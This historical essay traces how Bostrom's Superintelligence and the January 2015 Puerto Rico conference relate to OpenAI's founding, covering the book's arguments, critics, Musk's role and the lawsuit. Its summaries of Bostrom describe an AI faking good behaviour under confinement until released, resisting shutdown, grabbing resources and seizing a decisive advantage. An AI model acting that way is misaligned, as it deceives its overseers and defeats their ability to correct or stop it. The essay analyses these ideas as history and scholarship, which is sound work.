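# Superintelligence, the 2015 Puerto Rico Conference and the Founding of OpenAI

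## AI laboratories and AI risk groups before OpenAI

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit research laboratory, announced on 11 December 2015 with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from donors (OpenAI, 2015). About seventeen months before the announcement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines cleverer than people might end humanity. Eleven months before the announcement, AI researchers and people worried about AI had met in Puerto Rico to discuss the technology's future, including that danger. Musk spoke at the meeting, and Altman publicly recommended the book. It is less clear how much the book or the meeting influenced the decision to start a laboratory. The founders also wanted to keep Google from having sole control of AI, and people also start organisations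 for money, status and control.

The AI systems of 2015 were narrow. A program that labelled photographs, for example, could do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Altman preferred to call it "superhuman machine intelligence" (SMI). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's future potential.

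People used these words loosely at the time. Altman wrote to Musk about "the first general AI", and OpenAI's launch announcement referred to "human-level AI", both meaning roughly AGI. The founders were not unusual in thinking such a machine possible. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review for philanthropists by the charity evaluator GiveWell, cited surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines being able to do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years.

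### Who was building AI and who was worrying about it

Of the AI laboratories, DeepMind aimed most openly at AGI. Demis Hassabis, a former child chess prodigy with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, founded it in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in January 2014, in what was then its largest European acquisition, according to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Hassabis stayed and led Google's work on general AI. The purchase alarmed Musk, but DeepMind's founders had already considered superintelligence. Legg had done his doctoral research on theoretical models of superintelligent machines.

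Google also had its own group, Google Brain, which worked on deep learning. In deep learning, engineers design a network that adapts to the data they feed it, rather than writing out a procedure for each task. By 2015 such networks had the best results in image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher in the field, was a research scientist at Google before becoming OpenAI's research director, as Fortune (2015) reported on launch day. Larry Page, who had founded Google with Sergey Brin, was its chief executive. Facebook had a serious laboratory too, but in their emails OpenAI's founders most often named Google or DeepMind as their rival.

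The organisations that studied the dangers of AI were tiny by comparison. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects and had a budget of about $1 million for 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley did mathematical research meant to ensure that smarter-than-human AI turns out well, and took in $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico meeting, was run by volunteers. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others started it in March 2014.

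None of these groups was trying to build advanced AI, and GiveWell judged that very little of the work on its risks came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research, more than four times the annual budgets of the Oxford and Berkeley institutes. The funding figure in OpenAI's announcement was $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's gift.

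Apart from Sutskever, the main founders came from outside both the AI laboratories and the AI risk groups. Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in new companies and coaches their founders. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of Stripe, which processes online payments. They had money, connections and experience of building companies, but in the spring of 2015 they still lacked a research team.

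### From the book to the launch

Dates for the private messages below come from *OpenAI Email Archives*, Oliver Habryka's collection of emails from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman and OpenAI's own publications. Conn's *2015* (2015) lists the Future of Life Institute's events of that year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, compiled by volunteers, has most of the other dates. Altman's second essay must have appeared by 6 March 2015, the date of Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon*.

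| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| 22–24 October 2014 | Musk, speaking at an MIT symposium, calls AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" |
| 2–5 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds its Puerto Rico conference |
| 25 February 2015 | Altman publishes the first of two essays on machine intelligence |
| By 6 March 2015 | Altman publishes the second essay, which calls for regulation |
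| 6 May 2015 | Brockman announces his departure from Stripe |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman emails Musk to suggest an AI project at Y Combinator |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman sends Musk a plan for staff and governance, and Musk agrees to it |
| 1 July 2015 | The Future of Life Institute announces $7 million in grants to 37 research teams |
| About July 2015 | Altman hosts a dinner in Menlo Park, California, about starting an AI research organisation |
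| 20 November 2015 | Altman proposes a nonprofit called YC AI, and Musk asks for independence from Y Combinator |
| 22 November 2015 | Musk urges the founders to announce $1 billion in funding |
| 8 December 2015 | Musk and Altman exchange drafts of the announcement's opening |
| 11 December 2015 | The founders announce OpenAI |

The order of events is consistent with *Superintelligence* leading to the Puerto Rico conference, the conference to the essays, and the essays to OpenAI, but it is also consistent with other explanations. Brockman left Stripe nineteen days before Altman's first email to Musk. He wrote at the time that he had not decided what to build next, but he was going to start something.

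### Two arguments that are easy to confuse

The founders had two reasons for thinking advanced AI dangerous, and often gave both in one breath.

According to the loss-of-control argument, which was Bostrom's main concern, people might be unable to control the machine. Its makers could give it a goal that is slightly wrong or incomplete, and it would pursue exactly that goal with great ability. More resources help with almost any goal, so the machine might take resources that people need to live. GiveWell explained that this could happen even if the machine were not malicious and understood what people want. The control problem is how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers acts as they intend.

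The concentration argument is that even a perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous if one company or one person had it and nobody else had anything comparable. This differs a little from ordinary misuse, such as a criminal using a powerful tool, because even a well-meaning company would be a problem if it had power over everyone else. Altman's two cases for regulators in *Machine intelligence, part 2* are "malevolent humans" who turn AI against, say, financial markets, and an "accident" in which the machine acts unpredictably. The founders had concentration in mind when they wrote about Google.

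The arguments are separate. If engineers solved the control problem completely, the danger of losing control would disappear, but the danger of concentrated power would get worse, because whoever owned the machine could rely on it.

People who fear losing control of AI have reason to want slower progress, more safety research and perhaps fewer builders, while those who fear its concentration in a few hands have reason to want more builders and to spread the technology widely. Starting a new laboratory is an obvious response to the second fear, but a questionable response to the first unless the new laboratory is much more careful than the others.

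The founders mixed concerns about who would control AI with concerns about whether it would be safe. In the June 2015 plan in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman wanted AI for "individual empowerment" and, in the next sentence, safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk's draft of 8 December included a line about keeping the power of digital intelligence from becoming "overly concentrated". The launch announcement warned about the damage AI could do "if built or used incorrectly", which covers both accidents and misuse. That same month Altman told an interviewer that many AIs would be safer than one, because a single dominant AI might go "off the rails" or fall into the hands of a "Dr. Evil". The blogger Scott Alexander reproduced the exchange in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and complained that everyone in it kept asking who would "use" a superintelligence, as if it were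 a microwave. His complaint is fair if the control problem is hard, because handing out many machines that nobody can control does not obviously help.

The distinction can also help trace where an idea came from. GiveWell noted that hostile or political uses of AI had not been a major focus for the Oxford and Berkeley institutes. A founder who worried about machines escaping control was therefore repeating what those groups were known for, but a worry about Google is harder to trace to them. The test is rough, because Bostrom also wrote about a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate the world, and a reader could easily apply that to companies.

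### Telling influence from coincidence

Three questions help to judge whether the book, the meeting, or anything else influenced a founder: whether the founder was exposed to the idea, whether it appears in what the founder said or planned, and whether the founder would have acted the same way without it.

Exposure to ideas is usually the easiest to establish, but it proves the least. The names under the group photograph in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) include Musk, Sutskever, Hassabis and Bostrom, but not Altman, Brockman or Page. A photograph can miss people, and those who did not attend could pick up the same ideas elsewhere. Altman, for example, thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Dario Amodei, who was advising GiveWell on AI risk, among others, for reading drafts of his essays. Exposure also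 doesn't show that the ideas changed what someone did, since Hassabis heard the Puerto Rico discussions and went on running DeepMind.

Repeating an idea is better evidence of influence, particularly when someone adopts a distinctive argument or builds it into a plan that takes resources to carry out. Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that the most likely path to disaster is a machine that is indifferent to people and wipes them out in pursuit of some other goal. This is close to Bostrom's reasoning, and Altman praised Bostrom's book in the same post. A general warning that AI might be dangerous would be weaker evidence, because he could have got that idea from many films.

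Nobody can say with certainty whether the person would have acted anyway. It helps to look at what the person was doing before the exposure and what other motives would have led them to do. An ambitious investor with no fear of AI might have started a laboratory in 2015 because deep learning was working, but would have had less reason to make it a nonprofit or to propose, as Altman did that November, bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of dangerous technology. Such details are stronger evidence than general statements of concern, though even they can have other explanations, such as the need to recruit idealistic researchers.

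This history depends on which documents one trusts. In April 2026, Musk testified in his suit against Altman and OpenAI that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", meaning someone who favours the human species over others (quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Sworn testimony carries some weight, but Musk was speaking more than ten years later, when he knew how OpenAI had turned out. A high-minded account of the founding also helped his case, which rested on the claim that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable mission. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that he owned a competing, for-profit AI company. OpenAI's side had the opposite incentive, to portray Musk as seeking control.

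The trial did not settle which account was right, because the case ended before the jury could weigh its merits. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted their finding on 18 May 2026.

Private messages from 2015 deserve more weight than later accounts because they were written before anyone knew about ChatGPT, the lawsuit or the fortunes at stake. But they were not necessarily candid. Altman's email of 25 May went to Musk, a rich man who had been warning about AI in public since the previous year and whose help Altman wanted. When Altman wrote that AI probably could not be stopped and that someone other than Google should build it first, he may have believed it, expected Musk to like it, or both. His essays of February and March, written for other readers,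 made a strong argument about the danger of losing control of AI but did not complain about Google, so Altman at least did not invent the fear of AI for Musk's benefit.

The launch announcement should be read with more caution, since Musk told Altman three days earlier that its "whole point" was "to attract top talent". Its wording also differs between copies. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which the Future of Life Institute posted on launch day, includes a copy in which AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's site, the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely".

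The surviving emails are a selection. Lawyers chose exhibits that helped their clients, and OpenAI published its own batch in OpenAI (2024), under a headline accusing Musk of having wanted a for-profit company. Much of the discussion was never written down. Musk's full reply to Altman's first email was "Probably worth a conversation", and the next message in the collection is dated a month later. By then Altman had a plan for the staff, the building and the board.

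## Bostrom's Superintelligence and its first readers in technology

Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and Altman praised it in February 2015, before the two men planned OpenAI. It is less clear whether the book led them to found it, because Bostrom's advice did not include starting a laboratory.

Bostrom (2014) was more tentative in *Superintelligence* than his later reputation suggests. He wrote in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong, but he thought the usual alternative, ignoring the prospect of superintelligence, was substantially worse. He also wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough in AI being close, though he thought one somewhat likely this century.

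### How a clever machine could end humanity

Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine could, for example, have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. People tend to expect that a very intelligent machine would also be wise or kind, but Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the end.

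The thesis is about what is possible, but Bostrom also had a reason to expect strange goals in practice. A programmer can easily write code that counts digits of pi, but code that measures human flourishing would be extremely difficult to write, so a team in a hurry to get its AI working would probably choose a simple goal.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate goals. Bostrom listed five: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI with a goal that sounds harmless, such as counting sand, would have reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then no longer count, and to acquire more computers to check its total. People might get in its way, and their bodies contain atoms that it could use for something else.

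None of this matters much while the machine is weak. Bostrom therefore needed some reason to think that it might become strong before anyone could react, and he wrote the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

O is "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. R is "recalcitrance", how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all of O. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. After that, every gain in intelligence also increases the effort going into the next one.

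In Bostrom's numerical example, steady human effort has been doubling the system's capability every 18 months, because recalcitrance has been falling as intelligence rises. If recalcitrance keeps falling this way after the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom offered this only as an illustration. Nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave, and he accepted that the "takeoff" from human level to superintelligence might take decades rather than weeks.

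The speed of the takeoff affects whether rivals can keep up. Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the great powers had competed, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the second country was between 1 and 60 months behind the first. A fast takeoff would be over sooner than that. Even a takeoff lasting a year could leave one winner. If two projects were six months apart, and each needed nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, the leader would finish three months before the follower reached the crossover. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to disable every competitor and keep control permanently.

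The argument so far supports worries about Google as much as worries about machines. But Bostrom also thought it would be very hard to make the winning machine obey its makers. He divided the possible methods into limiting what a machine can do, for example by confining it, and shaping its goals. Testing a confined machine would not expose a hostile one that was clever enough, because it would behave well in order to be released. He called the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn". He also imagined how people might come to dismiss the danger. For years, each smarter generation of driverless cars would have fewer accidents, and everyone would conclude that smarter AI is safer.

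### The paperclip factory

In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI manages a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If it became superintelligent and nobody could stop it, it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips.

Asking for a limited number of paperclips would not solve the problem. If the owner asks for at least one million, the AI will keep making them after it reaches a million, because a careful reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly zero to having miscounted. Each extra paperclip makes a shortfall slightly less likely and does not conflict with the AI's goal. If the owner asks for exactly one million, extra paperclips would spoil the result, but the AI could still recount the existing ones, inspect each of them for defects, and build more and more computers to check whether its memory is reliable. Accepting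 anything from 999,000 to 1,001,000 would not help, because the AI still could not be certain that its count was right.

Bostrom argued that telling the AI to stop looking once it has a plan with a 95 per cent chance of success might not solve the problem. The first such plan it finds might be the one that makes success as likely as possible, and that plan would again involve building all the computers.

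Bostrom argued that it is much easier to convince oneself that one has found a solution than to find one, though he did not rule out a solution. It would not help if the AI understood what its owner meant, because it might use that knowledge only to pretend to care, so that the owner would not switch it off.

### Objections from economists and AI researchers

Critics who took the argument seriously mostly objected to the takeoff. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review, collected three objections. The economist Robin Hanson thought "intelligence" was just a name for having many good mental tools, so there was no one place to improve it, and a single project could not get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace checked whether technologies improve faster when people spend more on them, as Bostrom's ratio implies, and found surprisingly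 little evidence of a strong relationship. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might stall AI progress, leaving AI about as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, quotes his review.

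Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown an intelligence explosion to be worth studying now, but had not settled whether one would happen. That seems right. The unsettled question matters for OpenAI because, if Hanson was correct, no company was likely to get a decisive strategic advantage, and the case for a laboratory to stop Google from winning is much weaker. Google might still have become very powerful, but in the way large companies usually do.

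Goertzel (2015), in a review also called *Superintelligence*, complained that people who made this kind of argument slid from "possible" to "likely". He was trying to build AGI himself and thought the formal reasoning showed only how bad the worst cases would be. His complaint is partly fair. Bostrom called catastrophe a "plausible default outcome" and admitted that his reasoning had loose ends, but readers who remember only the paperclip example will come away more certain than he was. Goertzel also thought the danger came from one kind of AI, designed to maximise a reward, and that Bostrom had treated it as a danger of AI in general.

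Other researchers dismissed the subject. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Their skepticism was reasonable given the AI systems of the time, which could barely guide a robot to open a door.

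Brundage had already answered a series of newspaper articles that made the same point. His answer was that Bostrom had argued that keeping superintelligence safe might be so difficult that research should start now, even if the machines were decades away, and had not said that they were near. This answers the Mars comparison, and the objection has in any case become less convincing as AI has improved. A stronger version of it is that nobody can do much to make a machine safe before knowing how it will work.

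Bostrom half conceded this in the fable that opens his book. A flock of sparrows sets off to find an owl's egg, hoping to raise an owl that will help them build nests. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, wants to learn how to tame owls first. The two or three birds who stay behind to work on taming soon find it very difficult, especially with no owl to practise on. Bostrom still dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle.

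Etzioni also objected to who was making the argument. At a conference in March 2018, he said that Musk's side consisted of philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument" (Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*). This reasonably described most of the book's allies in 2014, but not all. In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Hassabis and Legg of DeepMind for extensive discussions. They may not have agreed with him, but they evidently thought the subject worth their time.

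### What Bostrom wanted developers to do

Scientists often argue that holding back a technology is futile because somebody else will develop it anyway. Bostrom noticed that they almost never make this argument when a government offers them more funding. He argued that even if every important technology will eventually arrive as long as research continues, it matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

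From this he drew a principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that increase existential risk, and speed up those that reduce it. For AI, this means getting research on control ahead of research on capability. Most of the good ideas about control were less than a decade old in 2014, so he thought superintelligence would probably be safer if it arrived later, and he even considered faster progress in computer hardware undesirable on balance. But he also thought a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from other threats, such as advanced nanotechnology, so it might be better for superintelligence to arrive first.

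Bostrom worried about competition because it discourages caution. A race can start whenever one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the rival is not close. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be about to succeed. A team that fears being overtaken spends less on safety and keeps its ideas about control to itself. Bostrom wrote that a race becomes more dangerous as more teams compete, and supported this with a simple mathematical model. He suggested that teams merge, or take a stake in each other's success, so that coming second would not mean losing everything.

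The broadest collaboration Bostrom considered was an international project to build safe superintelligence. It would have many sponsors, which should spread the gains more widely, but he thought it would need extremely tight control, perhaps with the scientists physically isolated and able to communicate with the outside world only through a single vetted channel. OpenAI's founders also wanted many people to benefit, but they proposed to distribute the technology itself.

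This was a plan for later. For the present, his last chapter recommends more analysis of the strategic problem and a network of donors and researchers who understand it. He also wanted technical work on safety and a promise from AI researchers to take extra precautions if superintelligence began to look close. *A Difficult Topic* (Bostrom, 2015), an essay written for the website Edge early in 2015, reduced the advice to the single priority of expanding the tiny field of research on the control problem. Bostrom thought the field mostly needed mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, and maybe philosophers.

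### Whether the book recommends a rival laboratory

The book's two closing chapters, which contain this advice, do not recommend founding a laboratory to compete with the existing ones, and several passages count against the idea. A new laboratory would add another competitor. Bostrom also warned that some research useful for controlling AI is useful for building it too, and that work which brings superintelligence closer could easily do more harm than good.

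A reader who already wanted to start a laboratory could still find encouragement in *Superintelligence*. Altman told Musk in May 2015 that AI probably could not be stopped, so it would be better if someone other than Google built it first. Bostrom did not think inevitability was a reason to give up on steering technology, but he did think it matters who builds AI. He wrote that a small project run by an altruist could, in principle, share the benefits fairly with everyone. In an endnote, he preferred even "unaccountable altruists" who did this over a single government that kept the gains for its own nation. In another, he suggested that if the control problem is extremely hard, a small project might have a better chance of solving it, because small teams vary more in ability and one of them might be exceptionally good.

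Bostrom also set out an argument, which he had found in the work of the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, for starting early on a dangerous technology. According to this argument, society will prepare for the technology only when a large effort to build it is under way. An effort that starts early has less to build on, so it will take longer to succeed and leave more time to prepare. The argument is very convenient for a founder, but Bostrom included it as an example of reasoning that plays on other people's irrationality, and said that he was not endorsing it.

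The book contains material for a defence of OpenAI, scattered through qualifications and endnotes, but does not propose any such organisation. Brundage complained that Bostrom offered few concrete suggestions and, in particular, did not explain how to get competing companies to invest in one another. One reader, a software developer commenting on *Superintelligence 28*, a March 2015 post from the same reading group, suggested that people worried about AI safety start a company to write safety-critical AI software, for drones for instance. Its team would then be ready to build a safe advanced AI when that became possible. Nothing suggests that Altman or Musk saw the comment, but the idea of building AI because one feared it was evidently easy to come up with.

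### The common good principle and OpenAI's mission

One of Bostrom's recommendations closely resembles a principle that OpenAI later adopted. His common good principle is that nobody should develop superintelligence except "for the benefit of all of humanity" and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals. He hoped that individuals and organisations working on AI would adopt it voluntarily, and that governments would later turn it into law and treaties. Bostrom adds in an endnote that "humanity" should not exclude the interests of animals or digital minds, and that the principle does not permit one developer to replace everyone else's moral views with its own.

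Bostrom wanted the norm established early, while nobody knew who would build superintelligence first. A company in 2014 could, for example, adopt what he called a "windfall clause", a promise to share with all of humanity any profits above a trillion dollars a year. The promise would cost the company practically nothing, because it was very unlikely to make that much money, but if it did build superintelligence, everyone would have a claim on the proceeds.

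In its launch announcement, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole". Its 2018 charter describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The words "all of humanity" also appear in Bostrom's principle, and at least two of OpenAI's founders knew of his book.

Even so, this is only a resemblance. Nobody has produced an email or draft in which a founder takes the wording from Bostrom. Ambitious nonprofits usually promise to benefit humanity, and Brundage pointed out that people had called for building shared values into new technology long before Bostrom did. The founders could also have taken the language from other sources, such as the Future of Life Institute, which was already calling its grants a programme for "beneficial AI" in the spring of 2015.

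Bostrom's principle also differs from OpenAI's mission because it sets a condition for anyone who builds superintelligence, rather than a purpose for one organisation. A company could satisfy the principle by joining somebody else's project or by not building anything. The mission fits what Bostrom hoped AI developers would say, but he warned that "pious words" would not make a dangerous technology safe.

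### Musk and Gates recommend the book

The Financial Times reviewed *Superintelligence* on 13 July 2014 and The Guardian four days later, according to the references in Wikipedia's article on the book. On 2 August, Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and wrote: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." By early September the book was on a New York Times list of best-selling science books. It gave Musk an argument he could cite, and he very likely drew in readers who would not otherwise have opened a dense book by an Oxford philosopher.

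Musk went further that October, at the MIT symposium where he called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. He said developing it was like "summoning the demon" and recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. The analogy illustrates the control problem, and the remedy Musk mentioned there was government oversight.

Musk said the same in private. On 19 November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had him to dinner with some of Facebook's executives and AI researchers, who tried to persuade him that he was wrong. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, told Metz that Musk would not change his mind and said, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." LeCun was recalling this more than three years later, but he had disagreed with Musk and had no obvious reason to make him look sincere.

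Khatchadourian reported that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended the book a few months later and, during a talk in China, asked how people who dismissed the problem could "not see what a huge challenge this is". Tegmark (2015) repeated the remark in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, a post of 8 April, and added that Gates had called the Future of Life Institute's new research programme "absolutely fantastic". Gates had no part in founding OpenAI, but his support made worry about superintelligence more respectable in Silicon Valley, where Altman was about to look for researchers and money.

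### What the book added for Musk

Musk was already worried about AI before the book came out. Google's purchase of DeepMind had alarmed him in January 2014, and The Verge reported on 18 June, weeks before the book's publication, that he was worried about AI research producing a real "Terminator". Bostrom also thanked him in the acknowledgements, among dozens of others, for extensive discussions, so the two had talked before the book was finished. Goertzel suggested in 2015 that the book might have been part of what alarmed Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking, but it could at most have strengthened a worry that Musk already had.

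Musk's public remarks of 2014 also show little sign of Bostrom's particular reasoning. He compared AI to nuclear weapons and demons, which a person could do without having heard of instrumental convergence, and Metz, summarizing Musk's fear in The New York Times, referred to "The Terminator", "The Matrix" and "2001: A Space Odyssey". The book probably gave Musk authority. After August 2014 he could refer doubters to an Oxford professor who had worked through the objections at length, instead of asking them to trust his instincts.

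Musk's donation is better evidence of the book's influence on him than his remarks are. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research, of which $1.5 million went to a centre led by Bostrom, as Brundage noted. The gift paid for research on control, as Bostrom had been recommending. However, Musk made it just after the Puerto Rico conference, so it cannot be attributed to the book alone.

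OpenAI fits the advice less well. Metz described its goal as superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control, and wrote that this clearly aligned Musk with Bostrom. The two agreed about the danger, but in 2014 Musk was already diverging from Bostrom on what to do about it. A few weeks after the dinner at Zuckerberg's house, he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers he could hire to work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

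## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015, about 80 AI researchers, executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for the Future of Life Institute's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The institute barred journalists and, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, did not disclose the conference until it was over. It also imposed a stricter version of the Chatham House rule, which usually lets people repeat what they heard without identifying the speaker. In San Juan, participants needed permission to pass on anyone's talk or remarks. The programme, the participants and the resulting documents are therefore much better known than what people said.

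The Future of Life Institute's record of the event lists eleven people on the organising committee. Four of them worked for Google: Peter Norvig, its director of research, and the three founders of DeepMind. Musk may already have distrusted Google, but the institute treated the company as a partner.

The conference had four themes: the economic impact of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, whether an intelligence explosion might follow, and law and ethics. Each theme had one three-hour session, with a few short talks followed by a panel. The economists discussed how to gain wealth from AI without wrecking the labour market, and the lawyers discussed, among other things, who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. Between sessions, people talked in small groups on the beach.

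The organisers separated discussion of when human-level AI would arrive from discussion of what it would do. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University spoke about creating human-level AI. In the programme, the organisers told participants to save questions about machines' goals and ethics for four o'clock.

### "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

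The four o'clock session was about the rapid machine self-improvement that Bostrom had described in his book. The organisers wanted to know what the outcome would probably be, whether anyone could contain such a machine, and what people could do now to improve the odds. The speakers were Bostrom, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn and Musk. The panel included Legg, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

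*The Road Ahead*, the slides for Bostrom's talk, began with four surveys about when machines would reach human-level intelligence. The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. After summarising his book, Bostrom called for theoretical progress on the control problem and more trust between AI developers and people working on safety. He also wanted to train safety experts and to make "serious AGI projects" aware enough of the risk to want to hire them.

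Bostrom thought that for the next two years the research needed support at the Oxford and Berkeley institutes, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a similar group at Cambridge University. He also listed possible new groups at Berkeley and at MIT or Harvard, with question marks, and named DeepMind and Vicarious as companies where some of the work could happen. He did not list a new AGI project. His list was more specific than the advice in his book, and it gave DeepMind a part in the solution.

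On one slide, Bostrom showed his common good principle and added that it was compatible with earning commercial rewards along the way. Musk was speaking in the same session, so he very probably saw it. That makes it a little more likely that Bostrom influenced the similar promise in OpenAI's mission, although it shows only that Musk came across the principle.

Selman, an AI researcher, had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009 for the field's main professional association. He recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the general feeling then was that the subject deserved careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

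Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on methods for reasoning and planning that had to be given a description of the world. Stanley, a robot car of 2005, had driven "blind". Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to these older methods. The ideas behind deep learning dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, which few people had predicted. Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu were also investing on a scale new to the field. Selman still saw large gaps. For example, people who read that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" know at once that "it" refers to the table, which machines in 2015 could not work out.

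Selman said there was no agreement on what to do. He compared AI with research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. Biologists had met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and accepted safety measures, including a ban on certain experiments. But their experiments carried immediate risks, and physical containment helped a great deal. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because self-driving cars need it too. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program that monitors the main one.

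Musk's talk matters most for the history of OpenAI, and it is the least documented. The programme links to slides for the other three speakers but not for him, and the confidentiality rule covered his remarks. These records don't show whether he complained about Google in front of DeepMind's founders or suggested anything like a new laboratory.

### Two founders present and two absent

The institute's list of participants has a short biography of each person. Musk's biography mentions that he had "highlighted the potential risks from advanced AI", and Sutskever's that he had earned his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. The list also includes Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley whose ideas for controlling AI were on Bostrom's slides. At least eleven participants worked for Google or DeepMind, including Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, and staff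 from its public policy and communications teams.

Altman and Brockman are not on the list. The list is incomplete, since it omits the writer Sam Harris and Musk's Tesla colleague J. B. Straubel, who are both named in the caption of the group photograph. But Altman and Brockman are not in the photograph either, so they were almost certainly not there.

It is hard to argue that the conference produced OpenAI, because Altman drew up the first plan. Ideas from the conference could have reached him through Muehlhauser, who was in San Juan and read drafts of Altman's essays, but Altman could also have got the same ideas from Bostrom's book.

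The conference is more likely to have influenced Musk and Sutskever. They spent a long weekend in the same hotel with people who took superintelligence seriously, and by the end of the year they were founding a laboratory together. It would be surprising if that weekend had made no difference. Still, Musk was worried before he came, and Fortune (2026) reported that in his testimony he credited his conversation with Page rather than the conference. The meeting, with its open letter and charitable donation, would have helped his lawsuit nearly as much, so he had little legal reason to credit Page instead.

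### An open letter that sceptics could sign

On 11 January the institute published an open letter. Essentially everyone at the conference had signed it by the end of the event, according to Conn. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 initial signatories, and more than 11,000 people eventually signed.

The letter's signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They thought AI might help to end disease and poverty. The strongest warning in the letter is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The letter does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence", or mention human extinction.

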